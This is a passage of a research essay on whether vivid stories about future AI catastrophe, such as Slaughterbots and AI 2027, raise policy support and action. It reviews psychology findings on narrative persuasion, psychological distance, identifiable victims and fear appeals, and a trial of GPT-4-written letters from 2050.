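# Do vivid stories about future AI catastrophe change policy support and action, or only raise concern?

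## The steps from a story to a political act, and how each is measured

Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. They often tell stories to convey this danger to others. A vivid narrative presents its message through characters, events and concrete detail rather than facts and figures. It is future-directed when its events are set in the future. Many people who write or film such narratives about AI want not only to worry their audience but also to bring about laws and treaties, or public pressure for them. Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether stories can do this, but more often for climate change than for AI, so conclusions about AI depend heavily on how far results about one danger hold for another.

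### Three stories about AI

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which runs for just under eight minutes, opens like a product launch. The head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and an explosive charge, and the drone blows open a mannequin's skull. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, paid for the production. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that experts were failing to convey the danger of autonomous weapons to the public and to people in power. A senior Pentagon official had assured him that such weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, but his fear was that anyone who owned them could launch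 as many as they liked. The institute reported more than 70 million views for the film in its press release for a sequel, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021).

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published online, has a different stated goal, predictive accuracy. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass people at every task, and it has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. The team also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer toward good futures, but the text describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation", so it would be a little unfair to judge it by the laws it produced.

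The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is fiction. A company named Galvanic builds an AI named Sable. According to The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, Sable kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer. The last part of the book asks for collective action on an unprecedented scale to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in an online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that the scenario is not a prediction and that "stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot".

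Storytellers on this subject have a harder job than someone warning about floods. Nobody has lived through the catastrophe itself, so they have to invent its victims. Climate campaigners can point to things their audience remembers. In a 2026 poll that the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago reports in EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate*, 94% of Americans had experienced an extreme climate event, such as unusual heat or wildfire, in the past year. Those people were 34 percentage points more likely than the rest to believe in climate change. (Some of that gap may run the other way, since believers may be quicker to call a hot day unusual.)

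The probability of these stories is also disputed, even among the people who tell them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", because most of the team expected slower progress. Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter*, on the Future of Life Institute's own site, that some critics thought *Slaughterbots* unrealistic. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and never state a theory that data could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, that any exact path is probably wrong but that all paths lead to the same end. That may be so, but every added detail makes a story more vivid and, taken literally, less likely to come true.

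AI warnings also differ from climate warnings in who gives them. Most climate scientists do not work in the oil industry, but *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that leading figures in the AI industry voice concern about extinction while their own companies race to develop the technology. A listener could take such a warning as inside knowledge or as a boast about the product.

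### From watching to acting

For a story to change policy through public pressure, roughly the following has to happen. A person comes across the story and pays attention. They feel something, perhaps fear or pity. Their concern rises, meaning that they say they are more worried, or judge the risk to be larger or more likely. They come to agree with a particular rule or programme (policy support), then put real money, time or effort into acting on it (costly action). Finally, policymakers respond.

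People do not always follow these steps in order. Someone may donate out of pity without coming to see the danger as more likely, and a minister who sees a film may act without public pressure. Separating the steps is still useful because a message can succeed at one and fail at the next. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), for example, parents read letters written as if from 2050. The letters raised empathy for future people but had no detectable effect on policy support or donations.

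Surveys show a similar drop from support to action. In George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, but only 49% thought global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress. The second figure is a measure of salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people vote on or name as most important. In a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC (2021), only 14% of American adults said they had ever contacted their elected representatives about energy or climate policy. The two surveys used different samples in different years, so the figures don't show one group of people dropping out along the way.

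*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk. This correlation doesn't show that raising other people's concern would increase their support, because the people who already see a high risk may differ from them in many other ways.

### What researchers record at each step

Concern is the easiest step to measure. AP-NORC (2025) asked 3,154 American adults how concerned they were about the environmental impacts of AI, with five answers running from "extremely" to "not at all", and 41% chose one of the top two. A scale like this takes seconds to fill in and picks up small shifts, but it doesn't measure what a person would give up.

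Questions about policy can get closer to that if they name a price. In the same survey, 56% supported a tax on companies for the carbon they emit. AP-NORC also asked about a carbon fee that would raise the respondent's own household energy costs, and picked the amount at random for each person:

| Who pays, and how much | Support |
|---|---|
| Companies, no amount stated | 56% |
| Own household, $1 a month | 38% |
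| Own household, $10 a month | 30% |
| Own household, $40 a month | 24% |
| Own household, $100 a month | 22% |

Support falls by 18 points from "companies pay" to "you pay a dollar", but by only 16 more from one dollar to a hundred. Much of the company tax's popularity seems to depend on respondents not having to pay it themselves. However, the company-tax and personal-payment questions differ in more than the price, so the first drop is not a clean measure of this effect.

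Polls on AI rules sometimes mention a drawback too, but it tends to affect the country rather than the respondent's own finances. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 97% of Americans in a Gallup survey wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, and that 80% would keep the rules even if that slowed AI development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority supported stricter regulation even when told that it might give China the lead.

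If 97% already agree, no story can raise agreement by much, and an experiment that asks only about "rules" could find no effect for that reason alone. Questions about stricter policies leave more room for support to rise. In forced-choice questions in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking for something close to that ban.

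Experimenters often measure costly action by paying each participant a small bonus, which the participant can keep or donate. In the trial by Powdthavee and colleagues, the bonus was 50 cents and the recipient was a tree-planting charity. Economists call such a choice incentive-compatible because people who give end up with less money. But the sum is very small, and money just received is easy to give away. Other experiments offer a link to a petition, or to a form for writing to a legislator, and log who clicks. Clicking is real behaviour, but it takes only a few seconds, and some people who click will never sign.

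Voting and marching take more effort, and researchers can measure them by asking people or by checking records, which give different results. According to a summary on the site PoliSciData, the face-to-face part of the American National Election Study overestimated 2012 turnout by at least 13 percentage points. Researchers tested several explanations: nonvoters may decline surveys, some respondents may lie, and the interview itself may prompt people to vote. To exclude people who lie about voting, the Pew Research Center counts someone as a 2024 voter only if the person reports having voted and also appears in the state's official turnout records.

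For the last step, researchers can look at whether legislators answer a message, how they vote, and what becomes law. A law that follows a film has many other possible causes.

### Why cheap answers overstate action

Stating an opinion takes little effort and can make the speaker look good. *Validation*, a check of survey answers against voting records in all fifty American states, found that the nonvoters who claimed to have voted were mainly politically engaged people, and that people misreported only where one answer was socially desirable. This is a problem for measuring activism by questionnaire, because the people most drawn to a political message may also exaggerate the most.

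Economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* pooled evidence from 50 papers and found that hypothetical payments were on average 3.2 times the real ones. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found a median ratio of 1.35 across 28 studies. The reviews cover different studies, but part of the gap probably comes from comparing a mean with a median. Murphy and colleagues found a heavily skewed distribution, in which a few very large overstatements would raise the mean but barely affect the median. The typical hypothetical payment may therefore be closer to 1.35 times the real one than to 3.2 times.

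Hypothetical choices do not always differ from real ones. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), people who chose between money sooner and more money later answered alike whether or not the payment was real. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants could keep money or spare another person an electric shock. As expected, they kept more when the money and the shocks were real. But the review also describes work by Kang and Camerer in which people paid more to avoid something unpleasant when the choice was real. I would not count on the same reversal with AI. Preventing a catastrophe is also a way of avoiding something unpleasant, but a bad outcome that a participant is about to face is very different from one that may arrive in ten years.

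People often fail to act on their intentions. About half of those who intend to take up a health behaviour don't do so, according to the meta-analyses cited in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, so intention accounts for about 17% of the differences in how much people exercise. More relevant to persuasion, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that when experiments produce medium-to-large changes in intention, behaviour shows only small-to-medium changes. Much of this evidence concerns health and exercise. The gap could well be wider in politics, since a person who exercises gets the benefit, while one letter to a senator rarely changes anything. Agreeing with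 a policy is also a weaker commitment than intending to act on it.

### How to read an experiment

Concern also changes outside experiments. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts rose from 41% in September 2025 to 53% in EPIC's 2026 poll. If a film had come out in between, the whole rise could have been wrongly attributed to it. Random assignment guards against this error because chance decides who gets the story. The groups then differ only by luck in everything else, and news that reaches one group also reaches the other.

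What an experiment can show about a story's effect depends on what the control group gets instead of the story. If the control group sees no message, the experiment tests whether the story has any effect at all. Testing whether telling a story adds anything to the facts requires a control group that reads a factual message about the same danger, because a story can easily have more effect than no message and still do no better than a fact sheet.

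Many researchers now also preregister their studies, which means they publish their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data. Without preregistration, a team that measured twenty outcomes could report only the one that happened to come out well.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert results into an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and the effect size is

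(average in the story group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation.

By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Each estimate has a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. People usually call a result null if its range includes zero, but null results can mean very different things.

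Suppose two teams test the same story about an AI disaster. Both measure policy support on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and both find that the story group scores 0.03 points higher than the control group. The first team has 50 people in each group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.62. This team has learned very little, because the story might have raised support by more than half a point, a good result for any campaign, or lowered it by nearly as much. The second team has 5,000 people in each group, and its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.09. Both results are null, but only the second team has good grounds for saying that the story made almost no difference to policy support, because its interval makes any gain above 0.1 points, or about 0.07 standard deviations, implausible.

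Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of a message's effect came through each route, such as empathy or fear. It needs more caution than the rest because experiments randomise who reads the story, but not who feels empathy. For example, if people on the political left both feel more for future generations and favour more regulation, empathy will appear to produce policy support even if it doesn't.

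## Theories of why vivid stories should persuade, and what pooled studies show

Psychologists have four main theories of why a vivid story might persuade people whom a factual report does not. They concern how remote a danger feels, how absorbed people become in a story, how much they pity a single named person, and how frightened they become. Researchers developed all four by studying subjects such as health, charity and everyday choices rather than AI. They have run enough experiments on each theory for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Those averages tend to be too high because journals have preferred studies that found an effect. Corrections for this publication bias, along with large replications, have greatly weakened the case for the theories about remoteness and named victims.

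### Distance and abstraction

According to construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), people picture, or "construe", psychologically distant things in outline and near things in detail. An event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (2015), Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues explain that outlines suit distant things because they apply in more situations. For example, a request to play some music makes sense almost anywhere, even where nobody has CDs and a request to play one would be useless.

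The theory also predicts that people who picture an event in outline focus on its purpose rather than the practical details, so when deciding, they care more about whether an option is desirable and less about whether it is feasible. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said how willing they were to sign up for various promotional campaigns. As the campaigns became less likely to take place, people became more willing to sign up for the attractive ones and less willing to sign up for the ones that were easy to take part in.

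An AI catastrophe is remote in several of these ways, since it lies in the future and many people doubt it will happen. The theory holds that distance and abstraction affect each other, so concrete detail should make an event feel nearer. A story about a named engineer in a particular office should therefore make the danger feel nearer than a probability estimate would.

Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, point out that the theory of psychological distance predicts people will weigh costs and benefits when an issue feels close, and broad values such as political ideology when it feels far away. It doesn't necessarily predict that people will do more about an issue that feels close, as campaigners often assume. If that is right, a story that makes an AI disaster feel closer could also make people think harder about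 what a treaty would cost them, which might not help the campaign.

Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect, both on how abstractly people think and on the judgments that follow. Many of the experiments resemble one published in 1998, in which Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing various things either tomorrow or next year, and then to choose between two descriptions of each action. "Locking a door", for example, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, as "securing the house". People who imagined acting next year chose the abstract description more often.

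This result has not held up well. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people, using the same kind of questionnaire for all four kinds of distance. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions.

| Kind of distance | Original experiment | 78 laboratories |
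|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |

The negative result for social distance turned out to come from a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions sounded more flattering, and people describe those close to them in flattering terms. When Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect fell to almost exactly zero. In a separate check, people rated the "far" versions as much more distant than the "near" ones, so weak manipulations are not an obvious explanation for the other small effects. A more basic problem with the earlier literature was that half of its experiments had 70 participants or fewer. An experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one for time.

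In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the replication, defenders of the theory object that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they read, that some translations changed the meaning, and that some manipulations were confusing. They also report a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of distance in time. But inattention can't explain much of the gap, because the estimate for time was still 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out everyone who had failed a comprehension question. Calderon and colleagues concede that their questionnaire captures only some of what the theory means by abstraction.

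Two other checks support the replication's result. A team led by Maier reanalysed the experiments from the 2015 meta-analysis, correcting for publication bias, and found that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Distance in time may still affect how abstractly people think, but probably not enough to base a campaign on.

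### Does distance stop people from acting?

Feeling far from a danger could discourage action for another reason, even if it doesn't make people think abstractly. Most research on this question concerns climate change.

*The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 articles and concluded that people are generally more willing to act when climate change seems close and concrete, although some of the studies found otherwise. Much of this evidence is correlational. For instance, in a survey of 5,815 New Zealanders, those who lived nearer the coast were more likely to believe in climate change and to support regulating emissions. Living near rising seas may partly explain this, but so may differences in income, age or politics.

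The experiments in the review are more informative. One team showed 333 Australians a multimedia message that presented climate change as either near or distant. Those who saw the near version were more concerned and reported stronger intentions to cut their emissions. In a mediation analysis, this was explained by people feeling less uncertain about climate change and thinking it more likely to affect people like themselves. Feeling that it was closer in time or place did not seem to matter. Mediation analysis should be interpreted cautiously, but if the same were true of AI, moving a story's disaster from 2050 to 2030 would achieve less than making its victims resemble the audience.

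In a Canadian experiment with 147 young adults, making the consequences feel imminent changed what people did only when combined with a message about what other people were doing. Participants who received both reported stronger intentions and, in the following weeks, greener behaviour. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it is relevant to any danger that one person can't remove alone.

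Keller and colleagues reviewed more studies, 84 in all, of which 51 were experiments. Making climate change seem closer increased green behaviour and policy support in some studies, reduced them in others and made no difference in the rest. Keller and colleagues suspect that these mixed results are partly due to how researchers use the theory. Trope and Liberman were describing a passing state, such as thinking about next year rather than tomorrow, whereas a person's sense of how far away climate change is may be a settled belief that a short video can't change.

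Contrary to the theory, the kinds of distance also don't always rise and fall together. Children who asked climate experts questions tended to place current impacts farther away geographically than future ones. Some residents of a flood-prone area deliberately kept climate change distant in their minds because its consequences were overwhelming. This was their way of coping with fear, so they might resist a campaign that made climate change feel closer.

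Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) challenge the idea most directly. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, they examined 27 opinion polls from around the world and argue that most people don't see climate change as distant. In one of those polls, 82% of European and 98% of Chinese respondents said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives, as Reynolds (2024) reports in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* Answers depend a good deal on the question, since only 21% in a British poll believed that climate change had already affected them significantly. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans in one survey thought that climate change was already under way, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023).

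They also argue that people who feel close to the problem don't necessarily do more about it. In some studies, people who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves strongly supported climate policy, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. Van Valkengoed and colleagues looked at 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, and found very little evidence that this increased climate action. Ben Newell, a psychologist who discussed the review for UNSW, concluded that campaigners would do better to build efficacy, people's belief that an action would work and that they can take it.

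Some later results are more favourable to the idea, so reducing psychological distance can work, but not reliably. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025), an exercise designed to reduce distance made people work harder to earn donations for a climate charity. In a 63-country megastudy, a similar exercise strengthened climate beliefs.

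The polls probably don't apply to AI, since an AI catastrophe is outside everyone's experience and a story may have more room to make it feel close. The weak link between closeness and action, which matters most to someone who wants a law passed, is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how close the threat felt to begin with.

### Absorption in a story

Transportation theory holds that a story persuades when it transports readers or viewers into its world, so that they lose touch with their surroundings. *Characterizing donation behavior from psychophysiological indices of narrative experience*, a study of stories and giving, describes three parts of this experience: following the story closely, picturing its world, and feeling strongly for its characters, above all with empathy. According to the theory, this leaves people little attention for arguing back, so they adopt some of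 the story's assumptions, often without noticing that anyone was trying to persuade them.

Green and Brock tested the idea in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient murders a little girl in a shopping mall, then filled in a questionnaire about how absorbed they had been. The most absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also circled fewer passages when asked to mark anything that seemed false. Labeling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

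That last finding should encourage anyone who writes about a future AI disaster, since such a story has to be invented. On this theory, readers don't need to believe that the events happened. The danger is that a detail will seem implausible and interrupt their absorption in the story. For example, a reader might stop to ask whether an AI could really design the cancer in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, and start arguing with the story instead of following it.

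However, Green and Brock measured how absorbed readers became and did not randomly assign absorption, which weakens their evidence. Readers who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping, in which case the belief came before the absorption.

Experiments that randomly assign people to read a story or not avoid this problem. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled them in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*. They reported their results as correlations (r), which convert approximately into standard deviations by the formula

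effect = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²).

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Correlation | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The average for behaviour in the bottom row comes from only five studies, and a couple of unusual results could move it a long way, so it doesn't establish that stories change behaviour more than they change minds. The other figures are small to medium, which is respectable for a single story, but they mostly compare a story with no story, not with a factual message.

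Other pooled studies are less encouraging. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies and found an average effect of only about 0.13 standard deviations. Stories worked when they were meant to get people to prevent or detect a disease, but not when they were meant to get people to give something up. They also had a reliable effect in audio or video but not in print. If the same is true of stories about AI, a film like *Slaughterbots* has an advantage over a book.

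Whether stories persuade better than facts depends on the subject. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared anecdotes with statistics across 61 studies. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved in the issue, as with a severe threat or their own health, and statistics were more persuasive when people had little emotional involvement. An AI catastrophe would be severe, but an audience that doesn't take it seriously may not feel involved. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) covered only 14 studies, but found that stories were more persuasive than other messages both immediately and at a later follow-up. This matters for politics because the chance to act may come months after people see a film.

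Fiction can also fail to persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* reports experiments in which watching an episode of the television series *The X-Files*, which is full of government conspiracies, made people no more inclined to believe in real ones. The samples were small, and the episode was made to entertain rather than to persuade. But films about murderous machines also look like entertainment, and audiences have enjoyed them for decades without worrying about them afterwards.

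### One victim or many

Charities often ask for money for one named child, even when millions are in need. They are relying on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to help one identified person than to help many people described by a statistic. The usual explanation is that a person with a name and a face immediately arouses sympathy, which leads people to give, while statistics lead people to calculate and so to feel less.

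*Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) contains the best-known evidence for the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to statistical victims. The researchers paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. In another experiment in the paper, telling people about the effect made them less generous to Rokia but no more generous to the statistical victims.

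The donations were real, so the study seemed to show that vividness can produce action that costs people money. It also suggests that a story about an AI catastrophe should follow one person and leave out the death toll, because the numbers would reduce readers' sympathy.

Later estimates of the effect are very small. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The effect was larger under some conditions, such as when the victim was a single child shown in a photograph, living in poverty and not to blame for it. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalysed these data in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found signs of publication bias. They also repeated two of the original experiments with about a thousand people and found no effect. Their confidence interval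 implied that reading about Rokia rather than the statistics explained at most 0.3% of the variation in how much people gave.

The donations in the replication were hypothetical. If everyone is generous with imaginary money, the difference in donations between Rokia's story and the statistics could disappear, so the replication alone doesn't prove that the effect is absent when the money is real. The tiny pooled average is harder to dismiss, and it is probably an overestimate.

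It is also unclear whether the theory applies to people who don't exist. Rokia was presented as a real child whom a donation might feed today, whereas a character who dies in a story set in 2040 is invented, and no donation can help her. However, *Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested one explanation for the effect and found that people take a danger more seriously when it threatens a large share of some group, even if the number of deaths is the same. A named victim is a group of one, so the danger threatens the whole group. Extinction threatens all of humanity, so stories about it might arouse some of the same concern without a named victim.

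Fear may do more than sympathy to make stories persuasive. *Hey, that could be me* describes an earlier experiment by the same team on stories that recommended a medical self-examination. People who were more absorbed in the stories felt more fear, sadness, surprise and compassion, but only fear predicted whether they intended to examine themselves.

### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal tries to persuade people by describing a threat in frightening terms. The most widely used theory of how it works is the extended parallel process model, which Witte introduced in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, people make two judgments, one after the other.

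*A Tailored Motivational Messages Library*, which applies the model to patients with a sleep disorder, explains that people first consider how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message. If it seems serious enough, they become frightened and look for a way to protect themselves. They then consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

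People who believe that the recommended action works and that they can take it try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. People who don't believe this are still frightened, so they try to control the fear. They may avoid the subject, play down the threat or decide that the message is manipulative. An older theory, protection motivation theory, also predicts that a message works best when both threat and efficacy are high. As *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* explains, Witte's model adds a separate defensive reaction in which people reject the message.

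The prediction for AI stories is that a film that convinces viewers they are all going to die, but gives them nothing useful to do, will lead some of them to dismiss the whole thing as science fiction. It might also leave those viewers harder to reach than before.

The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. It pooled 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. Messages that also told people what to do had a larger effect, but frightening messages without such advice still had a positive effect on average. Fear appeals were also more effective when they asked for something people need do only once, so they may work better for petitions than for movements that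 need members to keep participating.

Critics think such averages hide how much the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. In *Threatening Communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had already applied a much stricter test, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when efficacy was high, but had no significant effect when it was low. Greater efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high. In *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence*, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued that enthusiasts for fear campaigns overlook the need for high efficacy.

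Six studies are very few, and a fear appeal that "has no effect" in them may have a small one. But Tannenbaum and colleagues' average mixes behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. In the narrower field of road safety, *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* found that threatening messages frightened people a good deal without reliably changing how they drove. The article also discusses the psychologist Roy Baumeister's theory that emotions mainly serve to teach people lessons for next time, which would explain this result. On this theory, a driver who gets a fright while overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again, but someone who watches a film about an AI disaster has made no mistake to learn from.

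There is less disagreement about advice on how to cope. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, three meta-analyses agree that such advice makes a threatening message more effective. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a recent study of American students, had a similar result. Students' beliefs about the vaccine predicted their intentions better than the emotional course of the message did.

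### A danger that nobody can prevent alone

Almost all this research on fear concerns dangers that people can reduce by themselves. A smoker can quit and a student can get a vaccine. Nobody can protect their family from a misaligned superintelligence by acting alone. A worried citizen can vote, donate or write to a legislator, but that helps only if many others do the same and the government then acts, and probably only if other governments follow. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes about the largest threat imaginable and proposes a remedy that depends on worldwide action.

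The theories have conflicting implications for how a story should present a remedy. On Witte's model, the remedy must be believable, so it makes sense to stop and explain it. Transportation theory suggests that stopping to explain would interrupt the reader's absorption, and that an absorbing story can change beliefs even if it ends in despair. A writer could try to satisfy both by showing the remedy in the plot. *Empowering Stories* reports that people who became absorbed in stories with strong protagonists felt more in control of their own lives afterwards. But this approach would require a protagonist whom ordinary readers could imitate. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* gives them little to copy, because a small committee makes the crucial decision to slow down.

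The theories also disagree about scale. A larger death toll makes a threat more severe, and so more frightening, but in Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's experiments, statistics about many victims reduced giving to a single victim. The identifiable victim effect now looks small, so a writer probably loses little by mentioning that billions die.

The theories also conflict over how close the danger should seem. Witte's model implies that stories should make it feel close, because people won't fear something they think will never reach them. Construal level theory predicts that a danger that feels close makes people think about what is feasible, and feasibility is the weak point of a worldwide treaty. Someone who thinks of AI as a distant problem may support such a treaty on principle. The failed replications make this a minor worry, but there is also no strong evidence that making the danger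 feel close would in itself get people to act.

Witte's model may also help explain why a story could raise policy support without producing action. A person only has to believe that a treaty would work to agree with it, but to write to a senator, they also have to believe that their letter would make a difference. A frightening story about AI might persuade them that a treaty is needed without changing their view of whether writing a letter would help. Few of the pooled experiments measured support for a law, so this remains a guess.

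The four theories largely leave out other people, who decide whether collective action succeeds. In the Canadian climate experiment, a sense of urgency worked only alongside a message about what others were doing, which suggests that this gap is serious. Newell makes a related point about campaigns that describe the public as indifferent. Someone who hears that everyone else sees climate change as a future problem may well ask why they should act now.

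Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by comparing two equally gripping versions of the same AI disaster story, in which ordinary people campaign for a treaty. In one version they win the treaty in time, and in the other the campaign fails and everyone dies. If persuasion depends on absorption, both versions should persuade about equally well. If Witte is right, the hopeful version should lead to more letters and donations, and some readers of the bleak version should decide that the danger isn't real.

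## A trial of letters from the year 2050

The letters trial by Powdthavee and colleagues is probably the closest direct test of whether vivid stories about a future catastrophe change policy support and action. They measured empathy, policy support and real donations in the same people, preregistered their main analysis, and compared the stories with a factual message about the same future. The catastrophe was climate change, on which most adults already have an opinion, so the results may not fully apply to AI.

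### What the parents read

The participants were 1,654 American parents who had signed up for an online study called "Perspectives on Future Scenarios". Each parent was randomly assigned one of three kinds of text and received two texts of that kind, both describing life in 2050. In one, most of the public had supported an ambitious climate policy and things had gone well. In the other, most had rejected it and things had gone badly. Parents chose which to open first.

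The control group read "status reports", which were plain bullet-point lists. The report on the bad future mentions smog, wildfires, power cuts and expensive food. The second group read letters from an unnamed stranger. In the good letter, the stranger describes the view from an apartment window and a weekend hike through a former dustbowl now full of butterflies, while in the bad letter smog covers the city and the local park has become a dustbowl. The third group read much the same letters from their own future child. In the published example, Pat, a 35-year-old in Boston, tells "dad" about a wedding held under newly grown trees or, in the bad future, indoors because of the air quality. The language model GPT-4 wrote the letters.

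Unlike the reports, the letters have a narrator, explain how the world reached its state in 2050, and argue openly for the policies. In the good letter, governments finally act together at the end of 2030, and the writer calls higher income taxes a small price to pay. In the bad letter, fossil fuel companies defeat the policy with misinformation. If the letters had raised support, it would have been hard to tell whether the story or the argument was responsible.

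Afterwards, parents rated how likely each future seemed, how they felt about it, and how much empathy they had for people living in 2050. They also rated their support for the climate policies from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Finally, they chose whether to keep a 50-cent bonus or give all of it to One Tree Planted, a reforestation charity.

### More empathy, but no more support

The table shows how each letter group differed from the group that read the status reports, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals for policy support and donations are calculated from the published group averages and sizes.

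| Outcome | Stranger's letters | Own child's letters |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, in points | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Policy support, in points | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.15) |
| Share who donated, in percentage points | +3.6 (−2.1 to 9.4) | +4.3 (−1.6 to 10.1) |
| Likelihood of the good future, in points | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

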